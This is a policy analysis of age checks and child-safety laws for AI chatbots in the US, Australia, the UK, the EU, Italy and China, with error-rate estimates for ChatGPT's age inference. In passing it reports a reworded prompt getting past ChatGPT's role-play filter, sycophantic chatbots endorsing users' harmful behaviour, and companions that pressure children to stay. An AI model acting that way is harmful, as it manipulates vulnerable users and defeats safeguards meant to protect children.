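The test accounts may also have been unusual because the testers were adults at work. When they were active or how they wrote might have outweighed what they said about their age. A single claim to be 13 could be a joke or part of a story, so a cautious system would need more evidence. But OpenAI had promised to apply the safer version whenever it lacked the information to be confident about a user's age. That promise seems clearly to cover an account with a short history whose owner keeps saying she is 13.

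Age checks also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, whom ChatGPT put in its teen version. It suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers may all make the system more likely to treat a user as a minor. These complaints don't establish how common such errors are, and neither TechRadar nor OpenAI gives a rate.

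Persona, the firm that handles appeals from restricted adults, asks for an identity document in some cases and a selfie in others. Some users objected to providing either.

The appeal probably works least well for young adults, who need it most. Age inference is likely to mistake them for minors more often than it does older adults, and face scans also have trouble with them. A 45-year-old restricted by mistake can get the restriction lifted with one selfie, but a 19-year-old will have to show a document if Persona uses a buffer, which would require an estimated age some years above 18.

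### The errors at ChatGPT's scale

Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. Earlier that year, The Decoder put the number of weekly users under 18 at about 100 million. That leaves roughly 900 million adults.

The 12% miss rate in the first column below is a reported figure. The other three rates are assumptions, because OpenAI has not published a false flag rate or a newer miss rate.

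| | 12% miss rate (reported), 5% false flag rate (assumed) | 6% miss rate (assumed), 10% false flag rate (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Minors treated as adults | 12 million | 6 million |
| Minors restricted | 88 million | 94 million |
| Adults restricted by mistake | 45 million | 90 million |
| Adults as a share of everyone restricted | 34% | 49% |

In the first case, a third of the people in the teen version are adults, even though the system classifies 95% of adults correctly, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If the system still missed the same share of minors, OpenAI would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1% of adults to keep adults to a tenth of the people it restricts.

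Moving from the first case to the second protects 6 million more minors and restricts 45 million more adults, or between seven and eight adults for each extra minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the teen version limits adults and how well it protects minors. An adult who wants help with a spreadsheet may never notice she is in it, but one writing a violent novel will notice at once. The Institute's tests found serious gaps in the teen version.

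The 12 million figure is much too high if the 12% applies only to minors who claim to be adults, and too low if OpenAI's count of 100 million leaves out minors whose false ages it believed.

Appeals would also move many of the 45 million restricted adults to the adult version, but minors can take the selfie test too. If a tenth of the 88 million restricted minors tried it and 5% of those passed, another 440,000 minors would reach the adult version. Both rates are assumptions, and the second depends on the buffer that Persona uses.

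## What United States laws require

An age check always leaves some users' ages uncertain, so lawmakers have to decide how those users should be treated. Some American laws leave a child unprotected until the operator, the company that runs the chatbot, recognises her as a child. Others treat every user as a child until she shows otherwise, which inconveniences adults. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts 12 states that had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026.

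### Duties that begin when the operator knows

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has some rules that apply to users of every age. An operator must publish a plan for responding to suicidal users and tell people that they are talking to a program if they could reasonably believe otherwise.

Three more duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the operator must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

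This design is weak because the protections apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. A 14-year-old who gives her birth year as 1990 gets none of the three protections, and the operator has broken no rule. An operator that checks ages also takes on duties that a competitor can avoid by not checking. Most state laws narrow this gap by also covering operators that have reason to know a user's age, as Tobey and colleagues explain. A girl who mentions her eighth-grade teacher has probably given the operator reason to know she is a minor. Courts will have to decide how many such hints a company must notice, and whether it has to look for them.

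### Adam's Law: check everyone or protect everyone

From 1 July 2027, Adam's Law requires an operator in California either to determine the age of every user or to give every user the protections meant for children, so operators will no longer benefit from not knowing their users' ages. According to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), an operator can instead identify minors and exclude them, in which case it only has to check ages and publish an account of how it does so. For a company with few young customers, exclusion will probably be the cheapest way to comply.

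Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, invasion of their privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must also publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. Its default settings for children must switch off the chatbot's memory between conversations and limit push notifications.

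If an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it can choose to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to connect the child directly with a crisis line. The operator can therefore offer the crisis line instead when a child is afraid of a parent, but it could also comply without fixing slow parental alerts like those the Youth AI Safety Institute found in ChatGPT.

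How an operator determines age depends on how the user reaches the chatbot. In an app, it will rely mainly on the age signal created by the Digital Age Assurance Act, a separate 2025 California law. The Act requires the maker of a device's operating system, such as Apple or Google, to ask for the user's age when somebody sets up an account. The operating system and the app store then send the app a signal placing the user in one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The operator must request this signal when someone downloads and opens its app. Once the operator has the signal, the law treats the operator as knowing the user's age band.

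A web browser usually provides no such signal. An operator must then have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, a standard from California's 2024 social media law. Draft regulations that the state's attorney general proposed in May 2026 would accept face scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs that reveal only that someone is an adult, but would reject a typed-in birth date.

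The two routes can treat the same user differently, because the Digital Age Assurance Act requires the operating system to ask for an age but not to check the answer. A 15-year-old who entered a false birth date on her own phone could get the adult version in the app, while the same chatbot in her browser might ask to scan her face. The operating system's age signal should work better for younger children, whose parents are more likely to set up the phone.

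### New York's ban on features

New York's law of October 2026 bans specific behaviour, while most other states ask operators to take "reasonable measures" against risks such as romantic bonds or excessive praise, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, a chatbot talking to a minor in New York may not claim to be human, to be alive or to feel emotions. It also may not suggest that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, pose as an authority figure or present its replies as personal opinions. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) adds that the law bans unprompted emotional questions and content that promotes self-harm or is sexually explicit.

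These rules cover general assistants and are stricter than OpenAI's own. When a tester asked ChatGPT for its favourite colour, its answer presented a preference as its own. That would probably break the new law if the user were a 13-year-old in New York.

Operators must check users' ages and offer several ways to do so, at least one of which does not depend only on a government ID. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully collected data and any AI models trained on it. If a chatbot sent minors in the state a million replies a day, one in 10,000 broke a rule, and each of those counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a day.

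Tech:NYC, which represents the state's technology companies, says the law could cut teenagers off from tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. The banned features do not include explaining algebra, but a company that cannot stop its model from occasionally sounding like a friend may decide it is safer to exclude minors altogether.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, published before the vote, the Business Council of New York State argued that the state should first see how its earlier law on AI companions worked, because it had been in force for less than six months. But the earlier law, which took effect in November 2025, treats adults and minors alike, so waiting would not have shown how well special rules for minors work. The Assembly passed the new bill unanimously. Its sponsor developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New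 York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Common Sense Media has since called it the strongest law of its kind in the country.

### The federal GUARD Act

No federal law bans companion chatbots for minors, but a Senate bill would. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in October 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill required an account and an age check for anyone using a general chatbot for any purpose.

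The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the text and approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Medill, the journalism school of Northwestern University, reported the vote as 22 to 0 but described the bill as requiring all chatbots to verify ages, which was no longer true. In its current form, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) requires age checks only for AI companions. A chatbot counts as a companion if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways:

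- It persistently suggests affection or attachment towards the user, or takes part in conversations in which the user discloses emotions.
- It has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Character.AI would clearly qualify. ChatGPT might too, because many teenagers tell it how they feel and it answers sympathetically. A court would have to decide whether a sympathetic answer "simulates" emotional interaction or merely responds to the user's feelings.

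When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. Owners could use an identity document, a bank account, or an account with their phone's maker or app store if that company had already checked their documents. Operators could also accept other commercially reasonable methods, but not a birth date alone. They would have to repeat the check periodically and could not hire a checking firm with close ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They would have to bar anyone the check identified as a minor.

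The bill would require all general chatbots to state at the start of every conversation that they are not human and do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000, the same as the civil penalty for breaking the age-check rules.

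The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since 11 May, but the full Senate has apparently not voted on it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) keeps the older, broader text, which would require age checks for every chatbot user. Both bills lapse if neither chamber acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

On 29 June the House passed the KIDS Act, a package of child safety measures that includes crisis protocols for chatbots but no ban on companions. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with the Senate's versions leave the package's future unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation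 Clears Panel*.

In November, Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin also introduced a narrower bill to stop companies from using their terms of service to force cases about children harmed online into private arbitration. The change could matter to bereaved families. Law professor Myriam Gilles told senators that people whose lawsuits end in secret arbitration have a right to sue "in name only" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

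### The four designs compared

| | SB 243 (California) | Adam's Law (California) | New York's 2026 law | GUARD Act (Senate bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The operator knows the user is a minor | Any user, unless the operator has determined that she is an adult | Any user, unless a check shows that she is an adult | Any user of a companion |
| Age check | None required | Age signal in apps, a reasonable determination elsewhere; none if everyone gets the protections | Several methods, at least one not relying only on government ID | Proof of adulthood; a birth date alone is not enough |
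| Limits for minors | No sexually explicit images or urging to sexual conduct | Memory off by default, limited notifications | No claims to feelings, relationships or personal opinions; no unprompted emotional questions | No companions at all |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | Risk assessments and independent audits | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | Federal and state attorneys general; up to $250,000 per violation |
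| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | 1 January 2027 | 180 days after enactment, if Congress passes it |

Most other states' laws resemble SB 243, though they usually add a "reason to know" standard and rules against manipulating minors or encouraging dependence. Colorado's and Georgia's laws are closer to Adam's Law because they require operators to estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable methods. Georgia requires this only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. Rhode Island has no special rules for minors.

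Connecticut comes closest to banning companion chatbots for minors. It forbids offering one to minors if the operator could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A language model can produce almost any text with enough prompting, so a court that read the test strictly could apply it to nearly every companion chatbot. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill with a similar test.

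All 12 states require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Oregon's law also requires further intervention, based on clinical practice, if a user continues to express such thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis line. This requirement addresses the problem in the Raine case, where referrals to help did not stop the conversations.

The laws' definitions determine which products they cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have lobbied states to word their rules to exempt some key products.

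### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand information from companies without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, make money from users' engagement and enforce their age limits.

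Such a study normally ends in a public report, not a penalty, although the commission can open a separate case over what it learns. It can also take years; the commission ordered nine social media and video companies to hand over data in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Newsom signed SB 243 a month after the chatbot orders went out, without waiting for the results. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a survey of chatbot policy published in August, cites no findings from the chatbot inquiry.

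### The First Amendment

A company that challenges a chatbot law will probably argue that it restricts speech, and courts would then choose between two main tests. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and most laws fail. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important interest and a law that does not burden much more speech than necessary. The GUARD Act was written with strict scrutiny in mind, since the bill declares the protection of children from companions "a compelling governmental interest".

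In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify that users are adults if more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The challengers argued that adults would have to give up their anonymity to see lawful material. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a law to pass than the strict scrutiny the dissenters wanted. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep sexual material harmful to minors from children, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

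The decision helps states that want to keep minors out of erotic role play with chatbots. It gives less support to limits on friendly conversation, which is not obscene even for minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It refused to treat violence like sex, and held that a state must do more than point to studies linking the games with aggression, because "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

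If courts follow *Brown* and apply strict scrutiny, supporters of companion bans will have trouble justifying them with the existing evidence. The trials of companion chatbots involved adults and found little average effect on well-being, and a few terrible cases do not show how often harm occurs. The same evidence might be enough under intermediate scrutiny. A state could avoid both tests if a court held that a chatbot's output is not speech, a question the judge in the Garcia case left open.

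Some parts of a law may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than others. States can probably defend rules that switch off memory or late-night notifications, because they regulate what a product does, regardless of what it says. A chatbot's false claim to be a licensed therapist is a misleading claim about a service, which the First Amendment protects weakly at most. New York's ban on chatbots claiming to have feelings is more open to challenge because it depends on the meaning of the words, and a character who says "I missed you" may be part of a story that both the teenager and the company regard as fiction.

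Courts have ruled differently on other age-check laws. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media while the case continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In December 2025, a federal judge in Texas blocked a law that required app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded an app. He compared the law to making bookshops check the age of every customer at the door. The ruling was preliminary, and Texas appealed.

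In June 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio, which requires parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis criticise the judges for relying on alarming anecdotes and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated. They oppose these laws, but the Ohio ruling supports their earlier warning that the *Paxton* ruling would reach beyond pornography.

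NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in November 2026 to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It has also challenged the state's mental health warnings for social media, arguing that they force companies to "speak the state's preferred message". A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A requirement to tell users that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend, because nobody disputes that fact.

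News reports up to early December 2026 describe lawsuits against social media laws but apparently none against a state's chatbot law. The New York law is the most likely target because it takes effect soonest and has the broadest rules about what a chatbot may say.

### The case for banning companions for minors

Hawley told the committee that companion chatbots were grooming children and driving them to suicide. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the Assembly, cited the death of Adam Raine. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, he said legislators could no longer look parents in the eye and claim to take their children's safety seriously.

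However many children have died, supporters of a ban can also argue that a teen mode has to work in every reply. A small change of wording was enough to get past ChatGPT's filter on role play. A ban removes the child's whole relationship with the chatbot, so the child's safety no longer depends on each reply or on parents, many of whom never set up the controls that companies offer.

A ban on companion chatbots for minors depends entirely on the age check, because a minor who passes as an adult gets the full adult companion. A law that protects every user would still protect that minor. The definition of a companion chatbot also matters. If it covers only apps like Character.AI, most teenagers who confide in a chatbot can carry on, because they use ChatGPT. If it also covers ChatGPT, the ban could take away their homework help too, unless OpenAI offered minors a version that never discussed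 feelings.

Opponents add that nobody has shown that companion chatbots harm the average teenager. Supporters can answer that trials to test this would be hard to run ethically, so a legislature that waits for them may wait indefinitely. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it justifies a limited rule more easily than a total ban, because the same uncertainty applies to any benefits of the chatbots.

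### The case against bans and universal age checks

ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would cut young people off from support at hours when nobody else is available, in a country short of mental health professionals. This objection is strongest against the GUARD Act, whose definition could cover a chatbot that simply listens to a teenager's worries. It is weaker against New York's law, which lets a chatbot comfort a 15-year-old as long as it doesn't claim to care about her. The benefit is also uncertain, because the trials that found relief from loneliness involved adults, and the relief was mostly short-lived.

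ITIF also objects that age checks burden every adult in order to find the minors. It proposes a "child flag" instead, a setting that parents could turn on once per device and that apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to respect. Adult users would not have to do anything, and no chatbot company would collect anyone's documents. The proposal resembles California's age signal, except that California requires an age for every account and ITIF's flag is optional. The flag is therefore less intrusive, but a child whose parents never turn it on would be treated as an adult, and those children may be the ones who most need protection.

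Civil liberties arguments against the GUARD Act have focused on its breadth. An article listed in Ground News' *Senate panel advances bill to curb AI chatbot ‘companions’ for kids* warns that the bill could require age checks even on search engines that use AI. The article predates the committee's rewrite of the bill. The current Senate text largely resolves this objection by limiting age checks to companions, but the objection still applies to the House version.

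Critics also complain that legislators ban things they cannot define. ITIF's example is sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, which New York's bill listed as an unsafe feature and a draft of California's Adam's Law addressed. ITIF says one user may take "please" and "thank you" as politeness and another as flattery. A draft of a parallel California bill was more precise. It defined sycophancy as validating users mainly to keep them engaged, and prohibited it only when it was likely to substantially impair their judgment. Courtesy would not meet that test, but a company might still struggle to prove why its model agreed with someone.

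ITIF also cites a study which found that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad, and concludes that users want agreeable language. That preference is a reason for concern, however. The California Legislature's analysis describes Stanford research in which AI-generated answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they had been right.

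## What other countries require

Outside the United States, legislators wrote most of the rules that now apply to chatbots for other purposes, such as regulating pornography sites, social media or the handling of personal data. Whether these rules cover a companion chatbot can depend on details that matter little to a child, such as whether users can also message one another. The main exception is China, whose government wrote rules specifically for chatbots that imitate a personality.

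### Australia's rules on harmful content

Australia's broadest protection for minors who use chatbots is a set of nine codes on adult material. Online industry trade groups drafted the codes, which became legally enforceable when the eSafety Commissioner registered them. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* gives 9 March 2026 as the start date for the codes that cover generative AI.

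eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025) protects everyone under 18. For chatbots, it restricts pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, shocking images of violence, instructions for seriously injuring people, and anything that encourages suicide, self-injury or disordered eating.

eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) applies to any generative AI service that can produce such material, unless its controls make the risk "immaterial". It makes no difference whether the chatbot acts as a friend, so regulators mostly avoid the American difficulty of defining a companion. They need a definition only for chatbots built into social media and messaging services, which count if they simulate a friendship or an intimate relationship.

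The provider estimates how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material, and its duties depend on the answer:

- If the risk is high, it must check ages before giving access to the service or to the material.
- If the risk is moderate, it can either check ages or block the material for everybody, test its models regularly and fix what the tests find.
- If the risk is low, it has to do neither.

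A service whose main purpose is to produce such material automatically counts as high-risk. Other companies can often filter the material for all users instead of checking ages, much as Adam's Law in California lets an operator apply protections to everyone.

The codes allow providers to check age through photo ID, face scans, credit cards, digital identity wallets, a parent's confirmation, age inference by AI or age signals from another company. An unchecked birth date or a line in the terms of service that excludes children is not enough. The codes do not limit the share of children a method may fail to detect. A provider must consider whether its method is accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and a failure to stop some children does not by itself prove a breach. eSafety also expects providers to offer more than one method, accept something other than government ID and detect virtual private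 networks (VPNs), which can make a user in Sydney appear to be in another country.

eSafety looks for systemic failures and does not penalise children. It can direct a company to comply, and a company that ignores the direction risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026) names chatbots that can generate sexually explicit or other harmful material among its first priorities for the year.

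These codes do little about attachment, because a chatbot that tells a 13-year-old it missed her, or begs her to stay when she says goodnight, produces none of the restricted material. The Australian Parliament has tried to fill this gap with the Digital Duty of Care, a law it passed on 25 November 2026. Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026) explains that the law requires online services, including AI services, to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to consider addictive design when they assess risks. The law also lets people take legal action if a company harms them by breaching its duty.

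Kate Chaney, an independent member of Australia's parliament, proposed an amendment about chatbots, which the lower house passed with the government's support. Services must protect children from a set of harms, and the amendment adds to that set any chatbot designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

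The maximum fine under the new law is 5% of a company's global revenue, which exceeds the codes' maximum of A$49.5 million for any company with revenue above A$990 million. But regulators will have to show that a chatbot was designed to encourage dependence, which is harder than finding a pornographic image in a chat log. The law's first powers take effect in early December and cover apps that make fake nude images and penalties for ignoring removal notices.

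### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has also required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety's *How to assess if a service is an age-restricted social media platform* explains that the sole purpose of the platform, or a significant one, must be "online social interaction between two or more end-users". The rule therefore does not cover ordinary one-to-one chatbots, because each conversation has only one end-user. A service on which people publish characters, follow each other and comment might qualify if social interaction became a significant purpose.

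eSafety's *Social media 'ban' or delay FAQs* names ten platforms, among them Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and no chatbots. The rule still removes some chatbots from children's reach by accident. A 14-year-old who loses her Instagram account also loses the AI characters inside it, but she can keep talking to Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, which eSafety does not consider an age-restricted platform.

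Under Australia's under-16 social media ban, platforms can check age in several ways but may not force anyone to show government ID. The maximum penalty for breaking either the ban or the ID rule is A$109.2 million. In June 2026, Kate Chaney's *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026) called for extending the ban to chatbots. The lower house instead passed an amendment that put a duty on the companies.

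### The United Kingdom's "highly effective" checks

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires services that allow pornography, or that let users share material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use an age check that is "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. A service that bans such material for everyone can usually avoid the check. The "highly effective" standard now influences age checks well beyond Britain.

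The UK regulator, Ofcom, judges age checks by their technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, the same four qualities that appear in Australia's codes, but has not set a numerical threshold. According to Lueks and colleagues, Ofcom accepts digital ID services, credit card checks, face scans, age checks by mobile networks and digital identity wallets, and rules out a box that says "I am over 18". It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

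British law doesn't say how many 17-year-olds a face-scanning program can mistake for adults and still count as "highly effective," so a company has to argue that its program meets the standard. Programs differ greatly in how often they make this mistake. A company that chose the worst one would surely fail, but one that chose a middling program could make a reasonable case.

The Act also misses many chatbots. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) says that it covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or publishes pornographic content. A site where users share characters they have made would probably qualify, but a companion app where each person talks privately to one character probably would not. A lonely teenager may be more likely to grow attached to the companion app. The Act's rule for pornography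 that a service publishes itself also excludes text-only material, so written erotic role play can fall outside it.

In February 2026, the UK Government (2026) proposed a power to require chatbots not covered by the Online Safety Act to protect users from illegal content. It would cover child sexual abuse material, but not flattery or attempts to keep users from leaving. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* describes two laws of April 2026, the Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. The firm expects ministers to use the powers these laws give them to amend the Online Safety Act by regulation, without another act of Parliament.

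The British government announced its main decisions on minors in June. According to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), several social media platforms will have to exclude under-16s by spring 2027. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role play. General chatbots will stay open to teenagers but must confirm that a user is an adult before enabling sexually explicit features.

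Critics object that companion apps whose main purpose is neither sex nor romance can also foster dependence. The ban would not cover a character that a 15-year-old invents as a best friend. Kendall said wider measures on chatbots would follow and ministers were still considering therapy apps.

The British government has stricter standards for AI in schools. The Department for Education tells suppliers not to make products that imply they have emotions or consciousness, or that try to "cultivate personal relationships with users". It also warns them against phrases such as "No one else will understand" and against prolonging conversations by design. These standards resemble New York's ban on companion features, but they apply to software students use in class, not to apps they use at home.

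Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, issued under data protection law, covers online services that children are likely to use. Under it, a company should either treat every user as a child or use a reliable method to tell children from adults. In 2023 the data protection regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to children of My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. The regulator did not have to decide whether My AI had harmed anybody. It closed the case in 2024, after Snap did a fuller assessment.

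### The European Union's five tests

The EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act, is much less strict about age checks than the British Act. Its Article 28 requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for those minors. It sets no minimum age and does not require platforms to collect extra personal data to work out who is a minor. Lueks and colleagues conclude that the EU law makes age checks recommended, and perhaps even politically expected, but not legally required.

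The European Commission's guidelines on Article 28 encourage effective checks for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling. They set out five tests for any method:

| Test | What the provider has to consider |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How precisely the method places a user above or below an age limit |
| Reliability | Whether it works consistently outside the laboratory and uses trustworthy data |
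| Robustness | How well it resists minors of the relevant age who try to get round it, and how securely it handles their data |
| Non-intrusiveness | Whether it uses only the data it strictly needs; if two methods work equally well, the provider must choose the less intrusive one |
| Non-discrimination | Whether it works for all minors, whatever their disability, language, sex, religion or ethnic origin |

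A method can pass one test and fail another. A document check may be accurate, but it shuts out a 16-year-old who has no document. A face scan needs no document, but most programs wrongly accept girls more often than boys. Age inference requires no action from the user, but the company may have to analyse months of private conversations. The guidelines leave the provider to weigh the tests against each other.

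Many chatbots also fall outside Article 28. It covers online platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and spread it to the public at their request, and a private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to the public. The article probably does cover chatbots built into social networks. It probably also covers sites that publish characters their users create, unless the company is small enough to be exempt. The guidelines advise platforms not to turn on built-in chatbots automatically or encourage minors to use them.

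General assistants that search the web could come under the strictest part of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025. Services above the threshold must reduce risks to minors' mental health, among other duties, and the Act suggests age assurance as one measure. The European Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, while national regulators oversee the rest.

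EU member states can set stricter rules. Germany limits hardcore pornography to closed groups of adults, and a service must reliably identify each member and authenticate them again at every visit. The repeat check makes it harder for a child to use an older sibling's account. For material suitable from age 16, German law accepts weaker methods, such as entering an identity card number.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to chatbots whether or not they are platforms. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A companion chatbot that makes children feel guilty for logging off might count as exploiting their age and materially distorting their behaviour. Significant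 harm is harder to show. Evidence about one product, such as a company's own research on its youngest users, would probably help a regulator more than the existing trials.

In November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92 for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose such a law. Unlike Australia's under-16 rule, the resolution treats AI companions and social networks alike.

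### Italy's case against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against a companion chatbot before any country had a law about such chatbots. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika's terms excluded minors, but the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender. The Garante also objected that the app's replies could be unsuitable for children, and that the company could not rely on a contract with users too young to make one.

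In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a legal basis for using people's data and had no age check when the Garante stepped in. It also found that the check Luka had since introduced was still deficient. The Garante also opened an inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app.

The Garante used the same law to halt ChatGPT in Italy in March 2023, partly because OpenAI did not check ages. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI had asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or were over 13 and had a parent's consent. British and Australian regulators now reject this kind of self-declaration.

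These cases rest on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Under Article 8, an online service that relies on consent to use a child's data needs a parent's consent if the child is below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16, and it must make "reasonable efforts" to check. Italy set the age at 14, and a 2025 Italian law also requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI at all.

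Data law lets a regulator act quickly because it doesn't have to prove that a chatbot harmed anyone. But Lueks and colleagues point out that an age-checking service is usually an online service itself, so it may need a child's age before it can lawfully ask for the data to estimate it. Data law also lets a 15-year-old in Rome consent to the use of her own data, and it doesn't limit how clingy a company can make its chatbot once the company has a legal basis and a sound age check.

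### China's rules for human-like chatbots

China's rules target emotional attachment. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, jointly issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as AI companions and virtual relationships.

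China prohibits human-like AI interaction services from generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Latham & Watkins says providers must also carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly people.

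*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the draft rules that China's government published in December 2025 as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. The draft would have required providers to offer a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders that the chatbot is not a person. Children would have needed a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional company, and the guardian could then have blocked particular characters and read summaries of the child's use. Providers would also have had to identify likely minors, move them into the minors' mode and let them appeal. The final rules may differ from the draft in some details.

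OpenAI and Meta have voluntarily built several of these ideas into their products, while China has put them into a legal draft. Checking ages is also easier in China because people must register phone numbers under their real names and many online services require a verified identity, though a child can still get around the checks by borrowing an adult's phone.

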